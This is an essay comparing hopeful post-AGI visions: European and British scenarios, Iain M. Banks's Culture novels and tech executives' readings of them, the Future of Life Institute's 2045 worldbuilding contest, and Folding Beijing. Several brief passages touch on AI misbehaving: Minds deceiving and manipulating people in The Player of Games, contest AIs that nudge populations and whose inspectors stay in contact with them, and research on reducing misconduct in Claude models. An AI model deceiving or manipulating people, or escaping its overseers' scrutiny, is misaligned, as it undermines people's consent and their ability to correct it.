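AI progress in 2026 has already overtaken the plateau in "A bright winter", but the scenario's idea of a good outcome is still informative. Nobody in it becomes a millionaire or owns a galaxy. Life is good partly because AI turned out to be less powerful than its makers had hoped, whereas Alexander promises readers more growth than the technology's greatest enthusiasts expect. Writing from the position of an observer without much of a vote, CFG also warns that concentrated control of chips and models threatens the sovereignty of everyone outside it, "the EU in particular".

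Scenarios written in Brussels have a home bias too. In the Berkeley scenario, America acts wisely, and in one from Brussels, Europe gets an opportunity and has the energy to take it. But in "Big AI", another Brussels scenario, a few American companies come to dominate and Europe stalls because of its internal divisions.

In 2023, the British Government Office for Science prepared scenarios for 2030 that treat the ownership of AI systems and access to them as one of five main uncertainties. One scenario is called "AI disappoints". It was sensible to include it, because a government has to plan for a technology's failure as well as its success. *AI 2040* starts from the premise that superintelligence is coming, so it has no need for such a scenario.

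Some of the contrast therefore comes from the task. A team that must prepare officials for several futures will treat ownership as a variable, while a team that recommends one future has to settle it. Texts from all three places describe powerful private AI companies, rivalry between states and governments struggling to keep up. These may be Western assumptions, or simply the situation in which everyone was writing. The differences between the texts are fairly specific. Sovereignty, local languages and carbon targets come from Brussels, while million-dollar dividends and markets in galaxies come mainly from Berkeley and partly from Oxford.

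## The Culture novels and how Silicon Valley reads them

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) described a society called the Culture in a series of science-fiction books published between 1987 and 2012. Nobody owns the AI in the Culture, whereas private companies still own it in the executives' essays and in *AI 2040*. The Culture has no money, and its population of about thirty trillion is thinly spread across the galaxy. AI systems called "Minds", which are vastly more capable than any human, run its starships and its Orbitals. Orbitals are ring-shaped artificial worlds that can each hold tens of billions of people. In many of the plots, the Culture meddles in a less fortunate society.

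*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how such a society might arise. A state or company can surround a rebellious enclave on a planet, but it has much less control over a ship or habitat that supplies its own needs, and blowing one up destroys whatever it might have contributed. The people aboard depend on one another to stay alive, so Banks expected them to develop quite different ideas about property. He summarized the result as "socialism within, anarchy without".

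He also believed that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market, though he admitted that this view was deeply unfashionable. He wrote that markets cannot distinguish between unused material and suffering people. He thought real planned economies had lacked the constant participation of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals and drawing up the plans, which he considered vital.

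### Four questions for the Culture

Banks wrote for readers of science fiction and had no AI product to sell. Banks said in a 2010 interview, which Roberts (2014) published in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that he had found British science fiction rather miserable and American science fiction too right-wing. He wanted British thoughtfulness with American energy and optimism.

The good life in the Culture belongs to individuals, including conscious machines. Humans live for 350 to 400 years, change sex over about a year if they wish, and release mood-altering drugs from their own glands. Nothing is compulsory, yet the most common household is a loosely related group of several generations sharing a home or a cluster of homes, and a person's full name includes the house they grew up in. Life in the Culture is therefore less solitary than in Zuckerberg's vision of a user with a personal agent.

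People in the Culture can have almost anything, but they are not especially acquisitive. They build habitats largely from space debris, leave planets wild and hand down aircraft through several generations. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so nobody, human or AI, has to work for anyone else.

Any citizen of the Culture can call a referendum, and everyone affected, including machines, gets one vote. There are no laws. A rude person stops getting invitations to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for life to prevent a second murder. But an AI usually carries out the voters' decision, while humans serve as liaison officers. Aboard a starship, humans rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and Banks joked that even the most arrogant ship pretends to listen to its guests.

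### Who cites Banks

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, has called the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future". In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) gathered this and similar remarks from social media posts, podcasts, essays and journalism.

| Reader | What he said or did | What it is evidence of |
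|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the series "formative" and a picture of how humanity could live alongside AI | Influence on his idea of the future |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described; named his family office Excession, after one of the novels | Identification with the books |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wrote that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy" | Agreement with values he finds in the books |
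| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon planned a television series | Taste, and a business interest |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Picked *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015 | Taste |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Nothing quoted; commentators compare OpenAI's vision with the Culture | Very little |

Enthusiasm for the Culture extends beyond the executives. Educating Silicon's *my ai reading list* (2025) describes it as by far the most common answer to what a good future after AI looks like. That is one blogger's impression and not a count, but the notes to an entry in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest also cite the Culture.

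Musk has made the strongest statement. He acknowledged in a July 2026 interview that his ideas about AI's impact came straight from Banks, according to the historian Ferguson (2026) in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*. Musk predicted that robots would produce more than anyone could consume, that money would lose its purpose, and that work would become optional, like growing vegetables when the shop sells them. The Economist's report on the same interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, gives his timetable as ten years.

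### The argument about Special Circumstances

Boucher and McAvan call technology's rich men a "broligarchy" in their title. Their argument centres on Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does the dirty work when the Culture interferes in other civilisations. In *The Player of Games*, Minds manipulate a champion player into entering the tournament that determines rank in a cruel empire. By the end, the emperor is dead and the empire is collapsing.

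Boucher and McAvan think technology leaders read such stories without the irony and find an excuse in them. Building advanced AI may put many people out of work soon, while the promised abundance comes later. A novel in which very clever agents do wrong for a kind and leisured civilization makes that trade-off look respectable. Boucher and McAvan compare this with the German jurist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to deal with an emergency. They regard the books as a "readymade", a prestigious picture of the future that executives can use when they need to justify themselves, but they do not claim that Banks determines what anybody builds.

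This is a reasonable account of how somebody could use the novels, but there is little evidence that anyone does. None of the executives' remarks they quote mentions Special Circumstances. They infer from the name of Musk's family office that he sees himself as a superior intelligence manipulating both AI and the American president, but a name is weak evidence for that.

A better example is Amodei, who chose *The Player of Games* to illustrate how the Culture's values win. In the novel, they win partly through deception by machines, and the empire's subjects have no say in it. But Amodei's choice of example doesn't necessarily mean he endorses all the methods behind the victory.

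Boucher and McAvan also described superintelligence as "a science-fictional guess" that helps companies justify the pain of automation. Progress during 2026 has made that description harder to defend. Someone with good reason to expect very capable AI might cite Banks simply because few other writers have described everyday life with it in such detail.

### Why rich people admire a socialist utopia

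Banks would probably have said that Silicon Valley reads the Culture novels selectively. When Roberts told him that some critics saw the Culture as an American libertarian ideal, he replied that he "pretty much despise[d]" American libertarianism, and asked how they had missed the absence of money and private property. He called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) criticizes Musk's understanding of Banks's work.

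The books also portray men with rockets unfavourably. In his essay, Banks wrote that a few determined megalomaniacs in the Culture like to have their own starship, which most people there consider wasteful. If the owner sets off to become "God or Emperor on some backward planet", the Culture is free to follow and stop them. One of its few strict rules is that the more someone wants power, the less of it they should have.

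Musk does predict the end of money, but at least in Ferguson's account, he does not explain how the people who own the robots would cease to own them. Hassabis leaves a similar gap. When Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, asked how wealth would be shared, Hassabis said he had not spent much time on the question. He explained "radical abundance", a phrase he was still using the following year (Lichtenberg, 2026), as a chain of technical results. Fusion, better batteries or superconductors would make energy almost free, cheap energy would make desalinated water and rocket fuel cheap, and asteroid mining would relieve other shortages. He accepted that people would still want power and that politics would have to deal with that. He also wondered whether something better than democracy might replace it. In Banks's account of planning, citizens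 had to take part from the start.

Silicon Valley's admirers of Banks also like him partly because they agree with him. Banks thought AI was inevitable, barring catastrophe, and hoped for machines "smarter and more decent than we are". He trusted technology partly because he had worked as a pay clerk on a power station site in the 1970s and remembered workers there using pocket calculators to check whether their employer was cheating them. He and Hassabis both expected machines to remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. Ferguson thinks they are both wrong, and doubts that AI will produce limitless abundance or share human priorities. His objection applies equally to Banks, who was a socialist, and to the billionaires who admire him.

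Banks even gave his rich readers a reason not to worry about ownership. He wrote that the socialism of space-dwellers would in the long run be "independent of the initial social and economic conditions which give rise to it". The owner of a rocket company could take this to mean that the rockets should come first and that fair distribution will follow. But in Banks's version, the founders of the Culture had to break away from nation-states and "autonomous commercial concerns", which include rocket companies. He said in the essay that this history was too complicated to tell, and admitted to Roberts that he had never worked it out. Because the novels leave out this struggle, billionaires can enjoy them without learning what happened to the rich when the Culture was founded.

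#### Freedom, Minds and meddling

Other critics find the explanation in the books themselves. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, the literary critic Alan Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale, enabled by the rule of the Minds. Raven adopts that reading for a new study of the novels in *cultural critique commencing*. He argues that left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates can love the same books because both are closer to the liberal centre than they think.

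The text supports the liberal reading on personal freedom. A society with no laws, no compulsion and complete control over one's own body would appeal to many libertarians, and it is close to the "biological freedom" that Amodei predicted. The reading is weaker on property, since liberals have usually defended private ownership and Banks abolished it in the Culture.

The admirers have understood Banks best on rule by Minds. A character in *Consider Phlebas*, the first novel, sides with the Culture's enemies because the Culture's people are "ruled by your machines". Banks presented the character's case fairly, but told Roberts that his own sympathies lay with the Culture: "La Culture: c'est moi." People who read the novels as an argument for letting wise AI make the big decisions are right that the idea is there, but they leave out its conditions, which are that nobody owns the AI and that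 every citizen can call a vote.

The novels express more doubt about intervention. Banks required the Culture to prove with statistics that its meddling generally does good. In *Look to Windward*, its interference sets off a civil war among a people called the Chelgrians. Banks described this as a mistake the Culture learns from. He compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers, except that the Culture had not made them poor. The lady does not ask the villagers whether they want her help. Amodei's coalition of democracies, which would offer AI's benefits to other countries in return for support, raises the same difficulty.

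Readers have therefore been selective about ownership, but the personal freedom and benevolent AI that appeal to them are in the text. Banks, a Scottish socialist, and several Californian capitalists all imagined secular worlds of abundance in which individuals do as they please, but they disagreed about property. That disagreement seems to be more about politics than geography. Banks himself called the Culture's politics socialist or communitarian, not specifically Scottish, and Ursula K. Le Guin, whom he admired, grew up in Berkeley and wrote *The Dispossessed*, one of the best-known novels about a society without private property.

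### Misreading the warnings

The historian Jill Lepore argues that Silicon Valley misreads science fiction in general. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) describes a world in which machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent, and nobody elected the corporations' owners. In *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, an interview with Kane, she traced the present form of this state to the libertarianism of the early internet, including a 1996 manifesto that declared cyberspace free of laws. She said writers have imagined such a state since the 1860s, nearly always as a nightmare. In her favourite example, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in cells where a machine supplies everything, until it breaks down and they die.

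Lepore thinks the people building the artificial state read a lot of science fiction and read it badly. Asked what they get wrong, she cited the writer Ted Chiang's 2017 argument that technologists who fear an AI that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences are describing their own companies.

Her criticism applies better to fiction written as a warning than to the Culture, which Banks intended as a good place to live. The Culture also differs from her artificial state in that its citizens vote and no corporation owns the Minds, but the two are otherwise quite similar.

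In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) judges that Silicon Valley's origin stories were "probably most shaped by mid-twentieth-century Anglophone science fiction". She compares these stories to the myths of the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, in which ancestors emerge from the ground at particular spots. Those myths justify the descendants' claims to the land, and a founder's tale of visionary disruption likewise justifies the founder's authority.

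She offers no data for this, and her own examples, which include the 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.* and two works from 1984, *Neuromancer* and *The Terminator*, fit it poorly. The Culture novels are also too late to count as mid-twentieth-century. Other critics whom Boucher and McAvan quote disagree about the period. The novelist Charles Stross blames classic American science fiction, while the journalist Sam Freedman blames the cyberpunk of the 1980s and 1990s. "Anglophone" is easier to defend than "mid-twentieth-century", because nearly all the favourites that Boucher and McAvan list for technology leaders were written in English.

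### Plans or decoration

Praising a book or naming a company after something in it shows only that somebody liked the book. Better evidence of influence would be an unusual feature of the book that appears in a reader's plans but not in the plans of people who never read it.

Musk's prediction of an economy without money is the best candidate for an idea influenced by the Culture novels, since few other forecasters expect money to disappear and he reportedly credits Banks. But it is still only a prediction, and his companies continue to charge for their products.

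Several other features that make the Culture unusual have not caught on in Silicon Valley. Its citizens mostly accept death after four centuries and consider it bad manners to treat dying as unnatural. They also do not want to fill the universe. Banks dismissed that idea by asking "where is the fun in that?", whereas *AI 2040* distributes tradable claims to galaxies. Zuckerberg recommended a Culture novel and then proposed a separate superintelligence for every person, which is almost the opposite of one Mind looking after billions.

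The handover of weapons to a trustworthy AI in *AI 2040* resembles rule by Minds, but *AI 2040* argues for it from the risks of coups and broken treaties, so the idea need not have come from Banks.

Fiction may have more effect on who joins the industry than on any particular plan. The blogger at Educating Silicon thinks that the stories people read in their teens give most of them something to pursue or avoid as adults. Hassabis, born in 1976, was the right age for the early Culture novels. If the blogger is right about people who work on AI, the novels would help explain why a certain kind of person enters the field. But it is equally possible that children who already liked the idea of thinking machines went looking for books about them.

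The evidence that stories affect AI systems themselves is firmer. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, points out that language models are trained on text that includes stories about AI, so old ideas of what AI might be can influence how a new model behaves. He cites Anthropic's use of stories about AI assistants giving sound advice. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on stories of well-behaved AI helped to reduce misconduct in older Claude models. Anthropic used those stories specifically to reduce misconduct, so the experiment cannot show how much a model picks up from ten Culture books among everything else in its training data.

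## The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave entrants a shared set of premises and asked them to imagine hopeful worlds in which AGI exists. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries competed for up to $100,000 in prizes, and 20 entries became finalists.

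The entrants wrote on the same topic, in the same format and for the same readers, so their worlds are easier to compare than a Scottish novel and a Californian essay. The contest was only an informal test of how much entrants' backgrounds matter, because they were self-selected and most of the public information is about the winners.

The organizers wanted to hear from new people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Yelizarova said the idea was "not just to keep talking to our existing community ecosystem". The institute's launch announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, also listed practical aims, including finding ideas for policy work, new collaborators and better ways to talk about AI.

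### What the rules settled in advance

The contest required every world to be set in 2045, when AGI had existed for at least five years. In each world, the United States, the European Union and China had kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, and India, Africa and South America were rising quickly. AI was transforming one sector after another. There had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looked bright.

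Each team had to submit:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point for every year, such as "GDP rises by 25%";
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in one person's life;
- answers to 14 prompts, nearly all limited to 250 words;
- an original piece of art, music or video.

Aguirre said the organizers had kept the rest of the world fairly similar to the present so that entrants would focus on AI. He added that the world was "pretty okay at the moment, at least for a lot of people". Readers will find that starting point more or less reasonable depending on where they live.

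Some readers of the announcement thought the rules contradicted each other. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so did not believe that the great powers of 2045 would be the same as today's. An organizer replied that the organizers wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and preferred to vary one thing at a time.

The rules also make the results harder to interpret, because a strong America and a strong China in every world would not be evidence of the entrants' own views. Every team had to explain who held power in the United States, the EU and China, with twice the usual word limit, and whether Americans' human rights had improved. Teams could then discuss rights in one other country of their choice. An entrant who thought the African Union would lead the world in AI by 2045 would have had trouble fitting the idea in.

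The stories had to follow an individual, so they could show a village meeting or three generations of a family only through one person's day. Teams also had to report on inequality and life expectancy, but they could answer every prompt without saying who owned the AI, a subject the company leaders largely left out.

*A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, by the blogger dw2 (2022), builds many assumptions into its data points. The share of people living in what The Economist classifies as "full democracies" rises from 6.4% in 2023 to 100% in 2041. China must therefore have become a democracy, but no event in the timeline explains how. The timeline also reports as good news that only 0.1% of people oppose AGI by 2038, and that a year later everyone over the age of ten spends at least seven hours a day, on 72 days a year, in training that the AGI has set up.

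### The prize-winning worlds

The judges awarded one first prize, two second prizes and five third prizes. The eight winning teams discussed their worlds in the Future of Life Institute's podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023). The table compares seven of these worlds. The eighth, *Computing Counsel*, came from a team of three and features AI advisers that help people make better decisions, according to the institute.

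| World and prize | Authors and base | Government | Economy | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light*, first | A programmer and philosopher in Auckland | A global alliance develops safe AI | Almost equal shares of all resources | Designs a life-extending medicine |
| *Core Central*, second | Seven researchers in Cambridge, England | Countries are about to vote on merging | People have little need to work | One AGI system coordinates most of the world |
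| *Peace Through Prophecy*, second | Three authors, one active on an effective altruist forum | Prediction markets and liquid democracy | Work is optional, but ambitious people can still make fortunes | Helps governments plan; an international project controls the best systems |
| *Crossing Points*, third | Five people in Britain | A UN consortium regulates AGI | Basic income; machines do much of the manual work | A few very expensive AGIs forecast the effects of policies |
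| *Digital Nations*, third | Three people in Nairobi | Voluntary nations without territory exist beside ordinary states | African countries grow richer; inequality falls only late | Artificial people live among humans and found nations |
| *AI for the People*, third | Two activists and an illustrator, United States | Citizens chosen by lot make laws | Basic income; people can sell their data | Lets people communicate with animals |
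| *Hall of Mirrors*, third | A former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two colleagues | Weak states, strong companies | Comfortable lives, great inequality | Limited AI everywhere; one AGI in quarantine |

Many entries besides the winners included some form of basic income, according to Guillaume Riesen, who hosted the podcast. This may have more to do with the brief than with the entrants' own views, because the brief asked about inequality in a world where machines can do most jobs.

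The worlds differ much more on power. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only organizations in America that can still do anything on a large scale. Michael Vassar, its main author, told the Future of Life Institute that this continued present trends. Chi Rainer Bornfree, who wrote *AI for the People* with Occupy Wall Street co-founder Micah White, was worried about corporate influence over AI and told the institute that AI could do far more if companies that have to make money were not its main developers. In *AI for the People*, citizens chosen by lot govern much as juries decide trials.

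Vassar and Bornfree both spent time in the Bay Area, Vassar at what was then the Singularity Institute and Bornfree at Berkeley. Their politics and careers explain the difference between their worlds better than geography does.

*Crossing Points* also reflects its authors' jobs. Elaine Czech, who studies technology for older people, and Vanessa Hanschke, who studies responsible AI, helped write a world where an Indonesian grandfather complains that his advanced medical AI does not understand his dialect. Hanschke, who is half Indonesian, told the Future of Life Institute that she had contributed that story, so her family background mattered too. The team also recognized that somebody has to charge and maintain the household robots, and that this work tends to fall on women. In their world, the most popular AI tutor started as a tool for training employees. When its company fails, an activist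 collective takes it over, a form of ownership that none of the company leaders proposed in their essays.

*To Light* came from Auckland, New Zealand, but its ideas are among the most familiar, so its author, Mako Yass, seems to have been influenced more by his reading than by his location. He gives every human an equal share of humanity's future resources. He calls these "cosmic endowment" shares, using a term associated with Bostrom, and they resemble the claims to galaxies that *AI 2040* proposed four years later. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that the biggest remaining problem in his world was people who refuse the life-extending medicine. Others leave them free to refuse, but try hard to change their minds. Amodei worried about the same people in "the opt-out problem".

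#### One AGI for everyone

The Cambridge team wrote the most centralized of these worlds. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), calls this world "Meraki"; the podcast calls it *Core Central*. Its main computer lies under Antarctica and directs smaller "Cores" for continents, regions and fields such as health. The smaller Cores handle much of the administration because messages take time to travel. Most people deal only with "Avatars", friendly embodied AI systems that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

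Countries join because the system helps those that already use it, and by 2045 they are about to vote on becoming a single state. Co-author John Burden told the Future of Life Institute that small countries could gain a voice while powerful ones might lose status, and that centralization could lead to totalitarianism without proper checks.

As a check, the team included a new UN agency that employs humans and Avatars to make sure that Core Central considers the values of many cultures. But an AI system created that agency, and some of its inspectors are in constant communication with the system they inspect. Burden also suggested that the Cores might nudge people towards policies that were unpopular at first, so a country that wanted to keep its own way of doing things would depend on the Cores to nudge gently.

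One member of the team complained that "Silicon Valley libertarianism" had given optimism a bad name and wanted a wider range of hopeful visions. In response, the team imagined a world that is not at all individualistic, with a well-meaning global administrator closer to the Culture's Minds than to Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence.

#### Government by forecast

*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, relies instead on better institutions, including prediction markets and liquid democracy. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. Liquid democracy lets citizens vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust.

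The reforms begin in China, where a 2024 campaign encourages local governments to automate paperwork and some provinces go much further. Other countries copy whatever works, for fear of falling behind. In the United States, voters still elect Congress, but Congress mainly adjusts an index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise the index. If they predict it would, the law passes automatically, provided it is easy to understand and respects basic rights. In 2038, military AI systems nearly start a war between China and the United States by reacting to each other's movements. By then, governments are competent enough to agree on international control of all the most advanced AI projects.

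The proposal separates what people want from how to get it, and Congress still has to decide how much weight to give each part of the index. Wagner did not expect the real world to be so lucky, and warned against treating any of the entries as a sign that AI safety will be achieved without deliberate effort.

The world also contains "charter cities", which are partly independent of their host countries and test new laws. Most are in Latin America, Africa and South East Asia. They are modelled on Próspera, a real project in Honduras backed by Silicon Valley investors. In April 2022, the month that entries closed, the Honduran congress voted to repeal the law that had made Próspera possible. People in the host countries may not want others to try out governments there.

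### Digital Nations

Conrad Whitaker, who moved to Kenya in 2014 and advises start-ups in Nairobi, found the contest through the books of Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. Whitaker recruited his friend Dexter Findley, an author and aid worker who has since returned to Britain. After working on their world for a long time, the two decided something was missing and invited Tracey Kamande, a Kenyan science educator, to add another perspective and act in their video.

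In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, Whitaker said that they wanted a less Western-centred view. They pursued this partly by filling the timeline with data that other audiences might not think of. He compared the effort to pulling teeth.

Their story begins in Tonga, a Pacific kingdom. Rising seas force most Tongans to leave, and the United Nations recognizes Tonga as a digital nation so that its people can remain a political community. It can issue passports and its own currency without controlling any land. Other groups then ask for the same status. People can join several digital nations and leave whenever they like. Whitaker guessed that there might be about as many digital nations as there are countries today, though fewer would have real power.

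In November 2022, a few months after the winners were announced, Tuvalu, another Pacific country, said it would become the first digital nation. D&AD's *The First Digital Nation* (2024) describes the project as a practical survival plan for a country of 12,000 people that expects to lose its land by 2050. The Nairobi team had not heard about the plan when they wrote their entry. Kamande found it sad that the idea was coming true so quickly.

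Tuvaluans facing the loss of their land want to preserve the nation they already belong to. In the contest entry *Digital Nations*, the same kind of loss becomes a precedent for people elsewhere who want to be free of the country they were born in. The team gave reasons for this step, but a Tongan might not see choosing a new nation as an extension of preserving an existing one.

In this world, freer trade and open borders in parts of Africa help to raise incomes, and Congo is free of extreme poverty by about 2038. But rapid population growth offsets some of the gains, and inequality barely falls until the AI systems suggest new ways to reduce it. Kamande said that Africans were already discussing open borders. She and Whitaker also talked about years of drought in Kenya, which gets most of its electricity from renewable sources and has done little to cause climate change.

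Humans raise the AI systems, called "digital persons", in nurseries. Strict control leaves them stunted or even suicidal, so their carers allow them to argue and make mistakes. They dislike thinking too fast, and they are wary of upgrading themselves because it might change who they are. The team chose these limits partly to avoid a runaway intelligence explosion, which would have broken the contest's rules. Some digital persons start their own nations. In the video, Kamande plays a digital person who tries to persuade people to join her nation.

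Whitaker had started reading Banks on Findley's recommendation. Kamande mentioned *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*, and said that if she had seen African women explaining such ideas when she was younger, the future would have felt closer to home. Working in Nairobi clearly affected the problems the team wrote about, but its influence on their solution, a nation that individuals choose and can leave, is much harder to see.

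When Riesen asked what they hoped people would take from the world, Whitaker talked about judging an explanation on its merits, whoever offers it. Kamande talked about acting for everyone's good and living in harmony despite disagreements. The two are friends and both praised open debate, so this contrast shouldn't be overstated. But if Kamande had been there from the start, the nations might have been harder to leave.

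### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan published *The Network State* in July 2022, less than three months after entries closed. He is an American technology investor and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". His book explains how to start a country much as one would start a company. A founder gathers an online community around a shared moral cause. Its members learn to act together, build an economy with their own cryptocurrency and buy land in many places. Once they have enough people, income and property, they ask existing governments to recognize them as a state.

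Both plans make citizenship a choice, include private currencies and depend on recognition from existing states. They differ most over land. A network state starts online and then acquires territory, whereas the first digital nation has lost its territory and continues without any. Srinivasan also gives the founder a central role, while the Nairobi team began with an old kingdom and later allowed AI systems to found nations.

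Whitaker said the team read Srinivasan's book only after writing their entry. He traced the idea to online groups that gradually gain power, and gave the example of his mother, who made political connections on Facebook and became active in politics from 2016. Srinivasan had promoted versions of his idea since at least 2013, so it could have reached Nairobi indirectly. Or perhaps people who work around start-ups, in Nairobi as elsewhere, tend to think of countries as things one can found, join and leave.

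Both schemes would suit people with savings and skills better than people who depend on a particular place. Even if a digital nation issued passports to people in Nairobi, somebody would still have to run the city's water supply. If well-paid residents moved their loyalty and taxes to a digital nation, their neighbours would be left with a poorer city.

### Who entered and who won

The 352 entrants lived in 44 countries, but that count is little evidence of how evenly they were spread. It would be the same if 309 of them had lived in one country and the other 43 had each lived in a different one. Residence is also a rough guide to background, as *Digital Nations* shows.

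How people heard about the contest probably mattered a great deal. The institute announced it on an effective altruist forum and on its own podcast. Whitaker found it through Tegmark's books, and Bornfree came across one of those books and the contest while researching AI. The Cambridge team studied existential risk professionally, Wagner wrote for the effective altruist forum, and Vassar had led an organization at the centre of the rationalist community. So although the organizers reached people outside their own circle, at least five of the eight top entries involved people who already worked on AI risk or had been reading about it.

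Entering also took a lot of time. The Millennium Project (2022), a foresight organization whose team won a fourth prize, reports about 500 registrations, so some seven in ten did not lead to an entry. Filling in the whole timeline meant inventing at least 48 events, and the stories and prompts allowed up to 5,750 more words. People with flexible jobs and experience of writing proposals had an advantage, especially if they wrote easily in English, the language of the announcement and the winners' interviews. The Millennium Project's team included the chairs of its Bolivian and Venezuelan branches and made its video in Spanish as well as English, but a first-time entrant in La Paz would not have had that kind of help.

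The contest's rules attracted some people and put off others. One forum reader lost enthusiasm because the premises seemed inconsistent. Yass, who won, entered mainly because he had seen people say the premises were impossible to satisfy. Looser rules might have led to a different winner.

The judges had to choose worlds that were plausible and aspirational, and both judgments depend partly on taste. They picked the 20 finalists before the public could comment, so public support could not change which entries they rejected. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner described the Cambridge entry as the sort of future history one might find in a UN report. A professional style like that probably helps an entry seem plausible.

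Ideas that are popular in this circle also do well elsewhere. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* presents *Cities of Orare*, the winner of a separate contest about 2045, in which AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa and then the world. Forecasting also repairs American politics in *AI 2040*. The winning entries alone cannot show whether judges favour the idea or whether it is common among entrants.

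The Future of Life Institute has continued to receive entries from Africa. *When the Machines Remembered Us* (Adekoya, 2025), written for its 2025 creative contest "Keep the Future Human", is about an economist in Lagos who looks back from 2050 through family conversations and archives. She concludes that values, not algorithms, saved the future. The role of memory and older relatives is unusual among these visions, but the moral is close to the contest's title.

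### What the losing entries could show

If the institute published all 144 entries, along with where the entrants grew up and lived, how they heard about the contest and what marks they received, researchers could hide the names and ask readers from several countries to classify each world by its ownership, government and way of life. Regional differences across the full set of entries would support the claim that background affects what people imagine. If the differences appeared only among the winners, the judging would be the more likely cause.

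The marks would also help readers judge the Nairobi team's success. One of the eight top entries came from Africa, which would be a good result if African teams had submitted seven of the 144 entries, and a poor one if they had submitted 40. Even then, eight winners are too few to prove much. By luck alone, a region with a fifth of the entries would miss all eight top prizes about one time in six. It would miss all 20 finalist places less than one time in a hundred, so the full shortlist would be a better test.

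The abandoned registrations might also be informative. If people in some countries often signed up but rarely finished, the language or the amount of work could be the reason, and the institute could try translated forms or a shorter brief. Even a complete set of entries would leave out people who never heard of the contest or did not want to imagine a future with AGI. Learning what they want requires going to them, as local organizations do when they design their own foresight exercises.

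## Chinese science fiction about AI and abundance

Everyone who entered the Future of Life Institute's contest wrote for an American organizer under its rules. Most Chinese science-fiction writers write first for readers at home, so their stories are a better place to look for futures that do not start from Western assumptions. Four stories published between 2005 and 2021 address many of the same questions as the Californian essays. In each, technology could provide plenty, and someone has to decide who receives it and what everyone else will do. None describes AGI in much detail, so they are closer to studies of automation, care and wealth than to complete post-AGI visions.

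### Work for fifty million people

Hao Jingfang wrote *Folding Beijing* in three days in December 2012, while a doctoral student in economics at Tsinghua University. In the story, eighty million people take turns living on the same ground. Every day the skyscrapers fold up and the earth flips over, while the people whose turn has ended sleep in beds that release a sedative gas. In each 48-hour cycle, the five million residents of First Space get 24 hours, the 25 million in Second Space get 16, and the 50 million in Third Space get eight, all at night. Divided by population, First Space's share of time is thirty times Third Space's.

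Lao Dao sorts rubbish in Third Space. To pay for his foster daughter's kindergarten, he illegally carries a message to a woman in First Space, where he overhears an official called Wu Wen proposing a chemical process that would recycle the city's waste without workers. The old man who runs the city turns it down because tens of millions of people would lose their jobs. His secretary tells Wu Wen that others have suggested similar technology before.

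Lao Ge, who was born in Third Space and now organizes events in First Space, explains the economics over dinner. Once machines are cheaper than workers, output and unemployment rise together. Laws that protect workers make them more expensive, so employers hire even fewer. Europe responded by cutting everyone's working hours, which he thinks weakened its economy. Beijing instead cut the hours that poor people spend awake and kept them busy while they were awake. The poor do not notice inflation, because people who can afford loans spend the newly printed money, and the price of basic necessities stays the same.

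In *AI 2040*, the government lets the jobs disappear and pays people generously. Beijing's rulers do almost the reverse, keeping the jobs and rationing the hours people are awake. Hao also shows in unusual detail how they rule. Near the end, the old man delays the folding of the city so that his staff can correct a figure in a conference document. He then stops and reverses it because Wu Wen has left a data key in the banquet hall. The ground closes on Lao Dao's leg as he is climbing home, and the old man never finds out.

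In *Folding Time*, Rojas connects *Folding Beijing* to the city's migrant workers. The 2010 census counted nearly nine million, almost half the city's population, and the household registration system left most of them largely outside the social safety net. On this reading, the story exaggerates the Beijing of 2012 rather than presenting a distinctively Chinese idea of the future.

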